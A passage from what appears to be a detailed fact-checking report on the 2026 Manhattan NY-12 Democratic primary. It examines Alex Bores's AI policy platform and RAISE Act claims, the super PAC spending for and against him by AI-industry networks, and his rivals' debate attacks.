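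These remarks are much better evidence for Vlasto's charge than any list of donors. Bores plainly takes extinction seriously and would accept slower progress to avoid it. But if he finds 10 percent reasonable, he still thinks humanity will probably survive. He also sounded keen on the technology, telling the Editorial Board that he used AI all the time and hoped it would help people with autoimmune diseases such as his mother's multiple sclerosis. He told Klein that he had run every New York statute through a language model to find outdated paperwork rules, and had drafted a 60-page bill to repeal them.

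When Klein asked what lay behind the RAISE Act, Bores began with the industry's own warnings. Many AI executives had signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to nuclear war. Bores said the signers had also suggested a pause, but that was in a separate open letter. He repeated that Washington had never made the companies' voluntary promises binding. Companies had also told him that they could accept safety standards but would have to cut corners if their competitors did, so he wanted a legal minimum for all of them. He thus openly based his case for the bill partly on catastrophic risk, and he attributed that concern to the companies, some of whose leaders were now paying to defeat him.

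### The eight-point plan

In February, while the ICE ad was airing, Bores published a plan for national AI policy with 43 proposals. The table draws on a blogger's summary, *Proposed AI Policy Framework for Congress* (2026), and on reports by Axios and NBC.

| Subject, in Bores's order | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Children and students | Parents can see their children's AI conversations; age checks for risky services; a ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse material |
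| Personal data | A national privacy law; no sale of personal data; disclosure of what companies train on |
| Deepfakes | Standards for tracing where an image or recording came from; penalties for malicious fakes |
| Data centers | No rate increases for residents; private money for grid upgrades; faster approval for those using green energy |
| Workers | Company reports on AI-related job changes; no hiring or firing by AI alone; retraining; an "AI dividend" |
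| Frontier models | A national RAISE Act with independent safety tests; reports of cybersecurity incidents; accountability for harm |
| Government capacity | More technical experts; confidential disclosures by developers; contingency plans for catastrophe |
| Competitiveness | Federal research money; export controls; shared standards with allies |

Bores put the subject of the RAISE Act sixth and made planning for catastrophe one item in the seventh group. He began with issues that parents and tenants were more likely to worry about. He told Nichols that the campaign had become "a live focus group" on AI, in which people asked what it would mean for their children, their jobs and the environment.

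On electricity, Bores told Klein that the grid badly needs upgrading and that taxpayers or customers normally pay for it. He saw AI companies as another source of funding because they have plenty of money and are desperate to build quickly. He would let a data center connect to the grid sooner if it ran mostly on renewable power and paid for both its own connection and an extra fee toward improving the rest of the grid. Data centers that refused would wait longer. Klein was skeptical because he had heard promises of a modern grid since 2009, and Bores told him his cynicism was "warranted."

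The plan doesn't fit the December ad's claim that Bores wanted "Albany bureaucrats" in charge. He told the Editorial Board that he agreed with one criticism of the RAISE Act, that "this shouldn't be settled in Albany." The plan also proposed faster permits for data centers and more federal money for research, which fits poorly with the charge that he wanted to "crush innovation." But it would have burdened the largest developers far more than the RAISE Act did, with compulsory outside testing, new disclosures and new taxes. Leading the Future had good reason to think that Bores would be a bigger problem for its donors if he reached Congress than he had been in Albany.

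By June the subject had almost completely changed. Bores's essay in The Nation is about who gets a say in how AI affects "our kids' brains, our jobs, or our environment", and it never mentions extinction. Those three concerns were a fair summary of his platform, but the essay also presents the RAISE Act as his record on the issue, and the act regulates none of them. Think Big had also blurred the difference between the act and such concerns in December, when it asked who should be shaping "AI safety for our kids".

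### The AI dividend

The February plan mentioned an AI dividend in a line about workers, and Bores laid out the details in an April memo. The program would pay Americans directly, but only "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. Bores compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. The program would also fund job training and government oversight of AI.

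He proposed three sources of money. The first was a "token tax", a modest tax on AI use, which companies measure in chunks of text called tokens. The second was a change to the tax code so that companies would gain less from investing in AI that replaces workers. The third was a government stake in the leading AI companies. He told Klein that the government would take this stake through warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. He would set the price so high that the warrants would be worth something only if a company became enormously valuable, as it might if its systems were doing most people's jobs. He argued that investors would accept this now but would call it confiscation if the government tried it after the companies had succeeded.

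Klein objected that AI will not take everyone's job at once. A truck driver earning $80,000 or more could lose his job and receive a basic income of $37,000, while Klein would receive the same amount and keep his podcast. Bores agreed that a basic income "by itself is insufficient" and added retraining, but conceded that retraining programs have a very poor record. The trigger in his memo was also vague, since economists could argue for years about whether AI had "meaningfully" displaced anyone.

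He had no complete answer on driverless taxis either, and said anyone who claimed to have the job losses figured out "is lying to you." He told both interviewers about a ride in Los Angeles when light rain stopped his Waymo for about 12 minutes, and Smith complained that a politician's bad trip was a funny basis for regulation. Bores suggested requiring taxi medallions, the city's costly operating permits, during a transition.

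The dividend fits poorly with the network's portrayal of Bores as a doomer, since someone who expects AI to wipe out humanity has little reason to design warrants that pay off when AI companies prosper. But the dividend did rest on a dramatic forecast. Bores told Klein there was a significant likelihood that AI would eventually automate all work.

### Is the RAISE Act the "strongest" law in the country?

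Bores said so throughout the campaign. He told the Editorial Board that the RAISE Act was the strongest AI safety law in the country and that he was "embarrassed by that fact".

California's SB 53 was the only close rival in force. New York's amended law is stricter on incident reports, repeat violations and oversight, but it lacks California's protection for whistleblowers. When Bores made the claim in May and June, California's law was already in effect and New York's was not. Calling New York's law the "strongest" is a defensible judgment about what the two states require of developers on paper, but it isn't a plain fact.

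Bores told the panel that New York went beyond California in requiring "more detailed safety plans". That is doubtful, because the amendments brought the required plans into line with California's. He was right that New York requires more when something goes wrong.

He was also more candid in conversation than in print. He told the panel that Hochul's changes "did significantly water down the bill" the legislature had passed. In his essay for The Nation, he mentioned a clash with her office and wrote, "we won," but did not say that the release ban and most of the fines were gone.

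### "Make an example" and the $10 million

Bores repeatedly said that the network had admitted wanting to "make an example" of him. In The Nation, he put the phrase in quotation marks and wrote that the network's founders had said it publicly. He told Klein and the Editorial Board much the same, but never said who had used the words or where. The phrase does not appear in the strategists' statements to CNBC, NBC or Politico Magazine.

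Bores seems to have taken part of what he attributed to the network from a journalist. In March, Politico Magazine wrote that the network's tactic was to "beat up on Bores so badly" that other politicians would "run the other direction" from regulating AI. In April, Bores told Klein that the network had publicly said it was making an example of him, and that it wanted to "beat up on me so bad" that politicians would "run in the opposite direction". The magazine had not presented its wording as a quotation from anyone at the network.

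Bores may still have been right about the network's aim. It announced him as its first target seven months before the primary and gave his bill as the reason, so it presumably wanted other legislators to notice. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that favors regulation, told Politico Magazine that the goal was "to scare other legislators into submission". But that is an opponent's interpretation, and Bores presented it as the network's own admission. Much like Think Big's claim that he built technology for ICE, this presented a plausible suspicion to voters as an established fact.

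Bores was inconsistent about when the network named the $10 million figure. He told the Editorial Board that it came "out of the gate" with a pledge of at least that much. In The Nation, he wrote that it first promised "millions" and named the figure three weeks later. Klein, who was sympathetic to him, said the network had suggested it might spend "up to" $10 million. Bores probably did not invent the number, but his claim that it was a minimum is unconfirmed.

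The network spent roughly $8 million against Bores, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, which is less than he claimed. A week before the vote, he wrote that Leading the Future "is spending $10 million" and warned of what would happen if "tens of millions of dollars in attack ads" could defeat a candidate. No one spent tens of millions attacking him. Outside spending on the whole race did reach that level, but more of it supported Bores than opposed him.

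He also told the Editorial Board in May that House Democratic leaders had "reportedly" advised candidates in close races not to talk about AI. In his June essay, he repeated the claim without the word "reportedly".

Bores told the Editorial Board that if he lost, every other member of Congress would conclude that trying to regulate AI "will end my career". He used this argument about making an example to make the primary matter to people who didn't live in Manhattan, but it risked hurting his own cause by encouraging nervous politicians to interpret his defeat that way.

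### Election night

Bores conceded at 10:13 p.m. on 23 June at the Freehand Hotel on Lexington Avenue. He began by congratulating Lasher, and when someone at the back booed, he laughed it off and called Lasher a dedicated public servant, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* (2026). City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026) quoted him as saying, "While we came up short, we made a mark that won't soon be forgotten."

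He also said, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI." In May he had named AI and technology, along with threats to democracy, as his reasons for running, but Leading the Future targeted him only after he had entered. In the rest of the passage, which Fortune (2026) quoted, he blamed "a handful of oligarchs" who opposed any regulation of their industry and had decided to make an example out of the race. "This was a huge and unprecedented fight," he told his supporters, "and we did not back down."

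## What did the groups backing Bores advertise, and how did his opponents use it?

The groups supporting Bores spent about two and a half times as much as Think Big spent against him, though on election night he blamed "a handful of oligarchs". Much of the groups' money also came from the AI industry, and by June Leading the Future was attacking him over it in its ads and statements to reporters.

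### Where the money came from

The largest of these groups was Jobs and Democracy PAC, part of a network called Public First. The network wants federal AI rules and opposes overriding state laws until those rules are strong. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, helps lead it. Axios reported in April that the network's central nonprofit, Public First Action, was tied to three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both. Leading the Future has nearly the same structure.

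Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. The nonprofit does not have to name its donors, and in April Anthropic was the only one disclosed. Carson said then that the nonprofit had more than $50 million on hand, so at least $30 million of it did not come from Anthropic's announced gift.

Jobs and Democracy had raised $20.74 million by the end of September, according to Transformer. About $15.4 million came directly from Public First Action and another $4.05 million from Public First PAC. The largest individual donor, Anthropic researcher Jan Leike, gave $100,000. Of the $18.49 million the super PAC reported spending on candidates by December, $15.03 million went to support Bores. It spent less than $2 million on each of the other candidates.

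A smaller super PAC, Dream NYC, also began spending in February. Despite its name, it registered with an address in Washington, D.C., City & State (2026) reported. By the end of March, Daniel Ziegler, a machine-learning researcher at Anthropic, had given it $290,000 and a trader at Jane Street had given $100,000, together almost all of the $402,510 that Transformer lists for that period. Ziegler gave his own money, not his employer's, and the group's name did not indicate who its donors were.

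Chris Larsen, the billionaire co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave all but $1,500 of the $3.52 million that You Can Push Back reported for the year to 31 May. Larsen told the New York Times that Think Big's attacks on Bores disgusted him and that he wanted to be a counterweight, according to City & State's *A cheat sheet to super PACs in the 2026 New York primaries* (2026). He may also have had a financial interest, since The American Prospect calls him an Anthropic investor.

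Guardrails Alliance, the last group to arrive, registered in May and bought its first ads on 18 June, five days before the vote. Wimbish lists its backers as the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors, the Working Families Party, two progressive groups and individual donors, some of them tech workers. It had raised $5 million and spent $250,000 of it on two videos for Bores. Its co-founder Shaunna Thomas said it did not intend to fight Leading the Future with "another set of billionaires", the approach most of Bores's other backers were taking.

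### What the ads told voters

Jobs and Democracy entered the race in mid-February with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government, less than half what Think Big had already spent attacking Bores. The February spot for Bores began, "Right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat."

"Right-wing" was a loose but defensible description of Leading the Future's largest donors, several of whom had given to Trump. It was a poor description of others in the network, such as Josh Vlasto, who came from New York Democratic politics, and the investor Ron Conway, who has long supported Democrats.

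The claim that they were trying to "buy" the seat is weaker, because Think Big supported no candidate in the district. It wanted to keep Bores out of Congress and apparently did not mind which of his opponents won. The groups that spent millions to elect a particular candidate were the ones supporting Bores and, later, the one supporting Micah Lasher.

The phrase was still in use in June, when a Guardrails Alliance video said that "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" were "spending millions to buy this congressional seat" and urged voters to "send them a message." The complaint was not hypocritical, since it came from teachers' unions. But anyone who saw only these ads would have thought that all the AI money in the race opposed Bores, when most of it supported him.

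During a commercial break in the televised debate on 4 June, a Think Big ad attacking Bores ran first, followed by two ads supporting him. In the first of those two, according to Izaguirre, a robotic voice claimed to be an AI super PAC with money from Trump's megadonors, "designed to destroy Alex Bores". Izaguirre does not identify the sponsor. City & State mentions an ad exposing Think Big's donors from Dream NYC, which an Anthropic employee helped fund, and this may have been the same ad.

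The robot was right about the donors but wrong about Think Big's purpose, since the group also spent money supporting 16 other candidates. The exaggeration is modest, because the campaign against Bores took up 43 percent of the group's spending on candidates. None of the quoted lines from the ads for Bores contains a factual claim as serious, or as poorly supported, as Think Big's statement that he built and sold technology for ICE.

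The other ad in that break presented Bores as a champion of the working class.

The passages reporters quoted from these ads don't mention the RAISE Act, its requirements, or the companies it covers, though mailers may have gone into more detail. Among the ads whose wording is on record, Think Big's December attack ad gave voters the most information about the bill, though much of it was wrong.

These groups supported Bores because he sponsored the act, which was popular, but praising it would not have distinguished him from Lasher, the other leading candidate, who had co-sponsored it. The attacks on Bores did distinguish him, because no AI company was spending money against Lasher. An ad about Trump's donors was also much easier to follow in 30 seconds than one about safety frameworks and 72-hour deadlines.

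Jack Schlossberg complained on X that fake accounts were working against him on Bores's behalf, and Politico then found at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting in favor of Bores. It gathered evidence suggesting a connection to Larsen's group, You Can Push Back, which declined to comment, according to Nguyen (2026), in *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election*. The connection is unproven, but if it is real, the group used much the same method as Leading the Future's nonprofit, which reporters had connected to undisclosed accounts mocking "doomers".

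### How much each side spent

The table shows the latest available figures for each group. The figures for Jobs and Democracy and Think Big come from Transformer's compilation of FEC filings and include reports filed long after the primary. Some of the other figures are earlier or less exact.

| Group | Main source of money | Purpose | Amount | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Public First Action | For Bores | $15.03 million | 1 December 2026 |
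| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million | July 2026 |
| Dream NYC | An Anthropic employee, early on | For Bores | About $2.3 million to $3 million | Estimate |
| Guardrails Alliance | Unions and progressive groups | For Bores | $250,000 | First ad buy, 18 June 2026 |
| Think Big | Leading the Future | Against Bores | $8.16 million | 1 December 2026 |
| Stand for New York | Michael Bloomberg | For Lasher | $10 million received | 20 June 2026 |
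| Nuestro PAC | Somos PAC and others | Against Lasher | Over $3 million | 19 June 2026 |

The Dream NYC figure is the published totals minus the other groups' amounts. Dream NYC's filings showed about $1.8 million by 11 June.

With that estimate, the four groups supporting Bores spent about $21 million. News organizations published very different totals for the race, mostly because they counted different groups on different days. A count from primary night gave $8.1 million for Think Big and $13.1 million for Jobs and Democracy, or $21.2 million combined. The NPR report carried by WYSU, which NPR updated in July, put spending by groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $23 million. That matches the combined total for the same two super PACs after later filings raised Jobs and Democracy's spending to $15.03 million.

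Nguyen's figure of $27.83 million, from the day of the primary, also includes Larsen's group and Dream NYC. Of that, $19.4 million was for Bores and $8.15 million was against him. The remaining $280,000 is about the size of the Guardrails Alliance ad buy. NPR's widest figure, more than $29 million, covers all AI and tech groups and includes the later filings.

*Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* (Campbell and Wuthmann, 2026) reports the highest total, more than $39 million from all outside interests. That includes the $10 million that former mayor Michael Bloomberg, for whom Lasher had once worked, put into a super PAC called Stand for New York. Bloomberg also vouched for Lasher in some of the candidate's own ads.

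In Fortune's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) wrongly says that the two AI companies "had just spent" that sum. OpenAI is not among Leading the Future's reported donors, although its president is. Larsen's millions did not come from Anthropic. Anthropic did give as a company, but to a nonprofit that mixed the gift with other people's money, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it paid for ads about Bores.

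The totals also leave out some spending because they cover only independent expenditures. By the end of May, You Can Push Back had reported $1.9 million in independent expenditures and another $1.04 million in operating costs, including $350,000 for "field program consulting". Not all of the group's spending was for Bores, as its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) shows $949,259 for Manny Rutinel, a candidate for Congress in Colorado.

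For most of the campaign, Bores's supporters could reasonably say that they were answering a bigger spender, but by the end they had spent more, even without counting Larsen. Transformer reported on 4 June that Jobs and Democracy had spent only $3.01 million for Bores. Think Big reported a total of $6.55 million in its 11 June filing, and Jobs and Democracy had reported no more than about $6 million by the next day, so the two were roughly level less than two weeks before the vote. Think Big then added about $1.6 million, while Jobs and Democracy added more than $9 million.

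On 12 June RWDSU (2026), a retail workers' union that praised Bores's coalition, called it "an assault on our democracy" for billionaires to "try to buy an election with a check for 10 million dollars". It described Bloomberg as the largest single donor in the race. That was probably true at the time, but Public First Action later put more into Jobs and Democracy than Bloomberg gave to Stand for New York. The union's statement would apply just as well to Larsen, a billionaire who was supporting Bores.

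### The attacks on Lasher

Nuestro PAC, a committee that says it mobilizes Latino voters, spent more than $3 million against Lasher in a race with no leading Latino candidate. In one filing, it reported spending $1.75 million on television and digital ads on 8 June. It placed them through Lim Consulting Services, a firm in Bethesda, Maryland, that also bought ads for Dream NYC.

Hell Gate's *Morning Spew* (2026) noted a week before the vote that New Yorkers would not learn who had paid for this until afterward. But City & State found some recent donors, including Somos PAC, which had just received a large donation from a fund belonging to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. (City & State mistakenly calls him Google's founder.) The magazine took the donation as a sign that Nuestro might be part of the fight over AI.

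That is only suggestive. Consultants work for many clients, so a shared ad buyer does not prove a shared donor, and Schmidt has many political interests. A stronger reason for suspicion comes from Colorado, where Public First put $2 million into Rutinel's race in this way, according to Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC*. The same network could have done this in Manhattan, but no published filing shows that it did.

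### "Bought and sold"

The Think Big ad in the debate's commercial break claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores. Vlasto had used the same phrase in May, when he named Anthropic, its investors and the effective altruism movement as the buyers. "Corporate interests" was a better choice for television because most Democratic primary voters dislike corporate money in politics, and few would have had an opinion about Anthropic.

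The phrase also hid what the dispute was about. AI investors and executives had paid for the ad, but a voter could easily have taken it for a warning from a group opposed to corporate influence.

Saying that someone has bought a politician implies that he did something, or will do something, in return for the money. The ad's quoted wording does not name any vote, amendment or promise that Bores gave in exchange. Bores could not legally direct the groups' spending or stop it, but he benefited greatly from it. Nguyen notes that the groups had spent more supporting Bores than his own campaign spent in the entire race, and that the campaign carefully avoided talking about the ones aligned with Anthropic. The spending gave Bores a reason to be grateful, which voters could find troubling without proof of a bargain.

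Shortly before the vote, a Leading the Future spokesperson told The New Republic that "Anthropic and its allies" had put $21 million behind Bores through five "dark-money super PACs". According to the magazine, the spokesperson also argued that Anthropic's side had started the spending war.

The sum was close to accurate, since Transformer counted $19.4 million on primary day and the final total was about $21 million. The part of the spokesperson's statement quoted in The New Republic does not name the five groups. Only four are known to have advertised for Bores, so the fifth may have been Nuestro PAC, whose attacks on Lasher indirectly helped Bores.

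The phrase "Anthropic and its allies" is harder to defend if the count included Guardrails Alliance, because teachers' unions are not part of Anthropic's network. Larsen could arguably be called an ally because he reportedly holds a stake in the company.

"Dark money" usually means political spending whose original donors the public cannot identify. The term fairly described most of Jobs and Democracy's money, about three-quarters of which came directly from a nonprofit with mostly unnamed donors. It did not apply to You Can Push Back, whose filings list Larsen's name, employer and street address. Leading the Future was also open to the same criticism it was making, since some of its own affiliates do not name their donors.

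The claim about who started the spending is false for this race. Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would target Bores, and Think Big reported $118,350 in independent expenditures before the end of that year, according to the FEC. Jobs and Democracy and Dream NYC bought their first ads for him the following February. Anthropic made its gift that same month and cited the money going to groups on the other side as one of its reasons.

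A broader version of the claim has some support. Adam Kovacevich of the tech industry group Chamber of Progress told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's growing involvement in AI legislation. Without that involvement, he said, "I don't think any of this would have happened necessarily." But lobbying for a bill is different from spending on elections, and the network's investors were the first in New York to move from lobbying to election spending.

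### Was Anthropic paying for rules that suited it?

Rival candidates' more serious charge, as City & State summarized it, was that Anthropic's reputation as the industry's "good guy" was a smokescreen and that Bores would be beholden to a large company seeking an ally in Congress.

Molly White, who runs the Citation Needed project and is critical of Leading the Future, made a similar argument about the whole industry. In *I'm launching Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*, she writes that Anthropic and its network claim to champion safety, but "these efforts often serve to disadvantage competitors rather than protect the public." She sees the fight as one between two rivals, each trying to shape the rules in its own favor.

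Regulation could plausibly benefit Anthropic, which sells itself as the careful AI company. If the law requires everyone to do what Anthropic already does, its competitors must pay to catch up while it pays little, and the government in effect endorses its sales pitch. Anthropic and OpenAI were also both planning to sell shares to the public, so both had a lot to gain or lose from how investors expected governments to treat them.

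The RAISE Act does not fit this account well, and White gives no example from it. When a company lobbies for regulation, critics usually worry that the rules will crush smaller rivals. The act's main duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals and leave start-ups almost untouched. The large rivals would also have little to change if legislators were right that they already published safety frameworks. The law therefore probably gives Anthropic only a small advantage.

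The timing also counts against the charge. The legislature passed the bill eight months before Anthropic's gift, and Governor Hochul signed it and outlined her amendments two months before the gift. Anthropic could have influenced the bill earlier and more cheaply when Bores consulted it during drafting. But he also consulted OpenAI, and the best-known result, dropping the independent audits, spared both companies an expense.

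Anthropic's network could still have been seeking future favors, as the rival candidates argued, since it was spending money to elect Bores, who wanted to write national AI law. But his platform would have been expensive for an AI company. It included compulsory independent testing of frontier models, a tax on AI use and a government stake in the leading AI companies, including Anthropic. The company may have liked the testing requirement and assumed that Congress would never pass the other two. Even so, if it only wanted to protect its profits, it could have backed a candidate whose platform threatened them less.

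Anthropic said it spent the money because it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy, and because "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" opposed to regulation. NPR, which quoted these remarks, discloses that Anthropic is one of its financial supporters. The claim about resources is easy to confirm, since Leading the Future had announced more than $100 million in commitments six months earlier. That explains why a company that sincerely wanted regulation would spend money in 2026. But a company that wanted an advantage over OpenAI could have given the same explanation, so it does little to settle Anthropic's motive.

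Jobs and Democracy's answer to The New Republic was less careful. A spokesperson said that "candidates who champion AI guardrails shouldn't have to stand alone against Big Tech." But Bores did not stand alone. Like the ads, the spokesperson contrasted good people with tech money, and did not mention that the super PAC's only publicly known corporate backer was one of the most valuable AI companies in the world.

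Kovacevich thought both networks were mainly sending signals to other politicians, which would explain their spending without Bores owing anyone a favor. In his view, Leading the Future was warning that it would come after anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First was showing that it would support anyone who pushed for them. This fits Jobs and Democracy's spending, four-fifths of which went to a single primary in a safe Democratic seat. Public First's leaders, he said, wanted to be able to say that "they elected a vocal AI regulation champion".

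## How did the other candidates in the primary respond?

Micah Lasher and Jack Schlossberg attacked the AI money supporting Bores, most forcefully in two televised debates in June. By then, outside groups had spent more supporting Bores than opposing him. His main rivals did not argue that the RAISE Act went too far, and in the debates and interviews that reporters covered, none of them called him a doomer or brought up effective altruism.

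### Lasher's part in the act

Lasher had represented the Upper West Side in the State Assembly since early 2025, and he co-sponsored the act there. According to Walsh's profile in The Nation, *In the Race to Succeed Nadler*, Lasher also worked on a draft of the act with Brad Hoylman-Sigal, then a state senator, and was a little annoyed at how much credit Bores got.

It is hard to judge how much Lasher contributed to the RAISE Act. A co-sponsor in Albany may have helped shape a bill or only signed on to it, and other accounts of the drafting are about Bores and Andrew Gounardes. Lasher does not seem to have said publicly what he thought of the parts Governor Hochul cut. He was once her policy director, and she endorsed him for Congress.

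Micah Lasher hardly campaigned on AI for much of the spring. In early April his campaign's *Platform and Policies* covered housing, abortion, gun control and even helicopter noise, but had no section on AI. AI also did not come up when Saltonstall (2026) asked him about his priorities that month in *An Interview With the UWS Elected Official Running to Represent the UWS*. One reader complained in the comments that Lasher's platform "conspicuously ignores AI and big tech regulation".

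In May, Micah Lasher's campaign published *Media*, a page of messages for outside groups. Candidates may not coordinate with super PACs, so many post such pages and hope that friendly groups will turn the text into ads. By convention, "see" marks a message for television and "read" marks one for the mail. Lasher wanted voters to see that he had gone to Minnesota to stand up to ICE, and to read about his positions on health care and redistricting. The page did not mention AI, Bores or Palantir, but it did say that Lasher believed "pages like this shouldn't exist" and had therefore written a bill to stop super PAC spending.

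A few weeks before the debates, Lasher apparently did not want his allies to make an issue of AI. But he argued to Walsh that the OpenAI attacks on Bores were "a very helpful distraction from the crypto industry's role in this election" and from a "much more complicated story" inside the AI industry.

When he mentioned the crypto industry, he chiefly meant Chris Larsen, the Ripple co-founder who was funding one of the super PACs supporting Bores. Larsen was an awkward ally for a candidate with labor support. Walsh notes that Larsen had backed a pro-crypto lawyer against Senator Elizabeth Warren in 2024 and was helping to lead a California group that opposed a wealth tax and wanted to curb unions' power.

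### The April forum

Four candidates met on 15 April at 92NY, a cultural center on the Upper East Side. According to Citizens Union's *NY-12 Primary Candidate Forum*, the organizers wanted to discuss the "abundance agenda", the idea that New York needs to build much more housing and infrastructure.

The other candidates don't seem to have responded when Bores brought up the attack ads near the start of a panel at 92NY. He said he had passed 30 bills in the Assembly and that "when you deliver real results, you make real enemies", and he blamed the mailers, television ads and texts on "three Trump megadonors". West Side Spirit's *NY-12 Candidates Take on Key Issues, Trump in Panel at 92NY* (2026) describes the candidates as "generally agreeable", and their main reported disagreement was over whether Congress could really remove Trump from office.

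Bores could still present himself that night as the target of AI money without anyone pointing out that he was also benefiting from it. Jobs and Democracy PAC had been advertising for him since February, so his rivals could have mentioned those ads.

### The debate of 4 June

The other candidates responded seven weeks later, in a debate on the local channel PIX11. Our Town's *NY-12 Candidates Battle It Out at “Fiesty” Democratic Debate* (2026) reports that a recent Emerson College poll had put Lasher at 22 percent, Bores at 20, Schlossberg at 11 and George Conway at 9. Lasher and Schlossberg both needed to take votes from Bores, and the first question, on protecting the district's jobs from AI, gave them a chance to try.

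Lasher used it within 30 seconds, according to City & State's *AI and crypto take center stage at NY-12 debate* (2026). He said that one candidate on the stage, not Bores, had stood up to big tech for more than a decade, voted consistently to regulate AI, and was "not backed by any of the big AI companies".

Lasher overstated some of this. He had been a legislator for only about a year and a half, so his voting record on AI was short. He was also not the only candidate there without an AI company's backing, since Schlossberg and Conway had none either. The "decade" presumably includes his years as chief of staff to the state attorney general, when, according to Jerry Nadler, he did a lot of antitrust work.

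Lasher's criticism of Bores was stronger. He said Bores "only wants to tell you half the story", Izaguirre reported. Lasher agreed that it was bad for one AI company to spend millions to defeat Bores, but said that Anthropic was spending $1 million to elect him and "a crypto billionaire" another $3.5 million. The $3.5 million matches what Larsen had given his super PAC, although the group had not yet spent it all. The $1 million was probably too low, since Jobs and Democracy had already spent about $3 million. Lasher also pointed out that a pro-crypto group had given Bores an "A" rating. The rating may be more relevant than Larsen's money, since such a group presumably rates candidates on their positions.

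Schlossberg then said the most important issue was whether the people writing the rules were disinterested or "in the pocket of the AI industry". He called Bores's proposals a "dream come true" for tech companies.

"With friends like these, who needs Republicans?" Bores replied, adding that "the Trump disinformation is coming from inside the party". But "disinformation" was the wrong word, because Lasher's claims about Anthropic and Larsen were largely true and anyone could check them against public filings. Bores did not rebut them. He turned to his own plan for jobs and said OpenAI would be thrilled if any of his opponents won. That is doubtful in Lasher's case, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted to stop the construction of data centers, which OpenAI needs.

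Schlossberg also repeated the network's other main charge, about Bores's years at Palantir, during a question about private immigration detention. The candidates argued over why Bores had left the company. "I quit Palantir because of the work with ICE," Bores said, according to Our Town. "I put my morals over my career." Bores usually gave this explanation, which doesn't mention any other reason he may have had.

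After a commercial break full of ads about him, Bores told viewers that he was nothing like the person in the attack ads. "I am terrifying to Trump's megadonors and apparently to my opponents as well," he said. In his closing remarks, he said the district deserved more than "establishment, entitlement, or even entertainment", which was roughly how his supporters saw the other three candidates.

Lasher continued his criticism after the cameras stopped, sarcastically telling reporters that he commended Bores for "perpetrating a fraud on the voters". Bores's speeches did leave out the money supporting him, but a one-sided speech is not enough to make a fraud, and the super PACs had reported their spending.

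Lasher was also benefiting from more outside money than Bores. At the time of the debate, City & State put the totals at more than $7.5 million for Lasher and more than $6.3 million for Bores, with $4.1 million against Bores and $129,000 against Lasher. Most of the money for Lasher came from Michael Bloomberg. Lasher could reasonably answer that Bloomberg does not run a frontier AI company, while Anthropic would have to obey any AI law Bores helped write, which is a narrower and better complaint than the one Lasher made about billionaires.

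### The second debate

Bores again faced the most sustained attacks in the 9 June debate, hosted by NY1 and WNYC at Baruch College, according to PoliticsNY's *NY-12 candidates split on Israel, clash over billionaire bucks in latest debate* (2026). This time Lasher also attacked Bores over Palantir, saying, "I chose public service. You chose Palantir," according to a New York Daily News report carried by ArcaMax.

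Unlike Think Big's ad about ICE, this comparison was accurate, since Bores chose to work at Palantir while Lasher worked in government. It was still a little unfair, because Bores had left the company in 2019 and been an elected legislator for two years longer than Lasher.

Bores treated his background as a qualification, saying he knew how tech companies worked from the inside, "and that's what terrifies them", according to *AI foe or crypto bro*, a repost of a Gothamist report. When Lasher returned to the subject of Larsen's super PAC, he said that "the crypto industry has entered the chat". In the exchanges that reporters quoted, Lasher did not mention Sam Bankman-Fried, although Bankman-Fried's help in 2022 would have suited an attack on crypto money.

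The moderators asked the five candidates when they had last used a chatbot, and four named Anthropic's Claude. Lasher had used it that morning to look up housing shortage statistics. Schlossberg joked that he had run the transcript of Bores's last debate through AI "just to see which policies would be favored by Anthropic", City & State reported, though a chatbot's guess is not evidence of what Anthropic wanted from Bores.

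Bores never fully answered questions about Public First's spending. When NOTUS asked him about it shortly before the vote for *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI* (2026), he said, "My record here is clear," and cited the RAISE Act. The act shows that he was willing to regulate Anthropic before its network spent anything on him, but not what he would do afterward. Lasher's campaign declined to comment for the same article, and Schlossberg's did not respond.

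### Schlossberg's case that the act was too weak

Schlossberg was the only leading candidate who criticized the bill itself, and his objection was the opposite of Leading the Future's. He explained his view in *Jack vs. the Tech Oligarchs*, an interview with JTP. The interviewer was a volunteer for his campaign and did not press him.

He called the act "fairly meaningless" because it had "nothing about jobs, nothing about kids, nothing about the environment". The act does leave out those subjects, and the criticism was apt because Bores campaigned on all three, but the act could still be useful without covering every harm.

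Schlossberg also said that the super PACs were attacking Bores because he was "bought and paid for" by the Anthropic-funded one, but Leading the Future had targeted Bores three months before Anthropic's network entered the race. Schlossberg's wording was close to Think Big's "bought and sold". He also said that Bores was "taking" millions from Anthropic, but the money went to outside groups.

On the AI dividend, he said AI companies wanted a fixed cost that they could pass on to consumers, and that a tax based on usage would punish start-ups more than rich companies. A tax on each token would rise with use, so it is not a fixed cost. But companies would probably pass some of it on, and a start-up that relies heavily on another company's model might struggle to absorb higher prices. The tax could exempt small firms.

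In the interview, Schlossberg did not mention the rest of Bores's plan, which includes public stakes in AI companies and is harder to describe as a "dream come true" for the industry.

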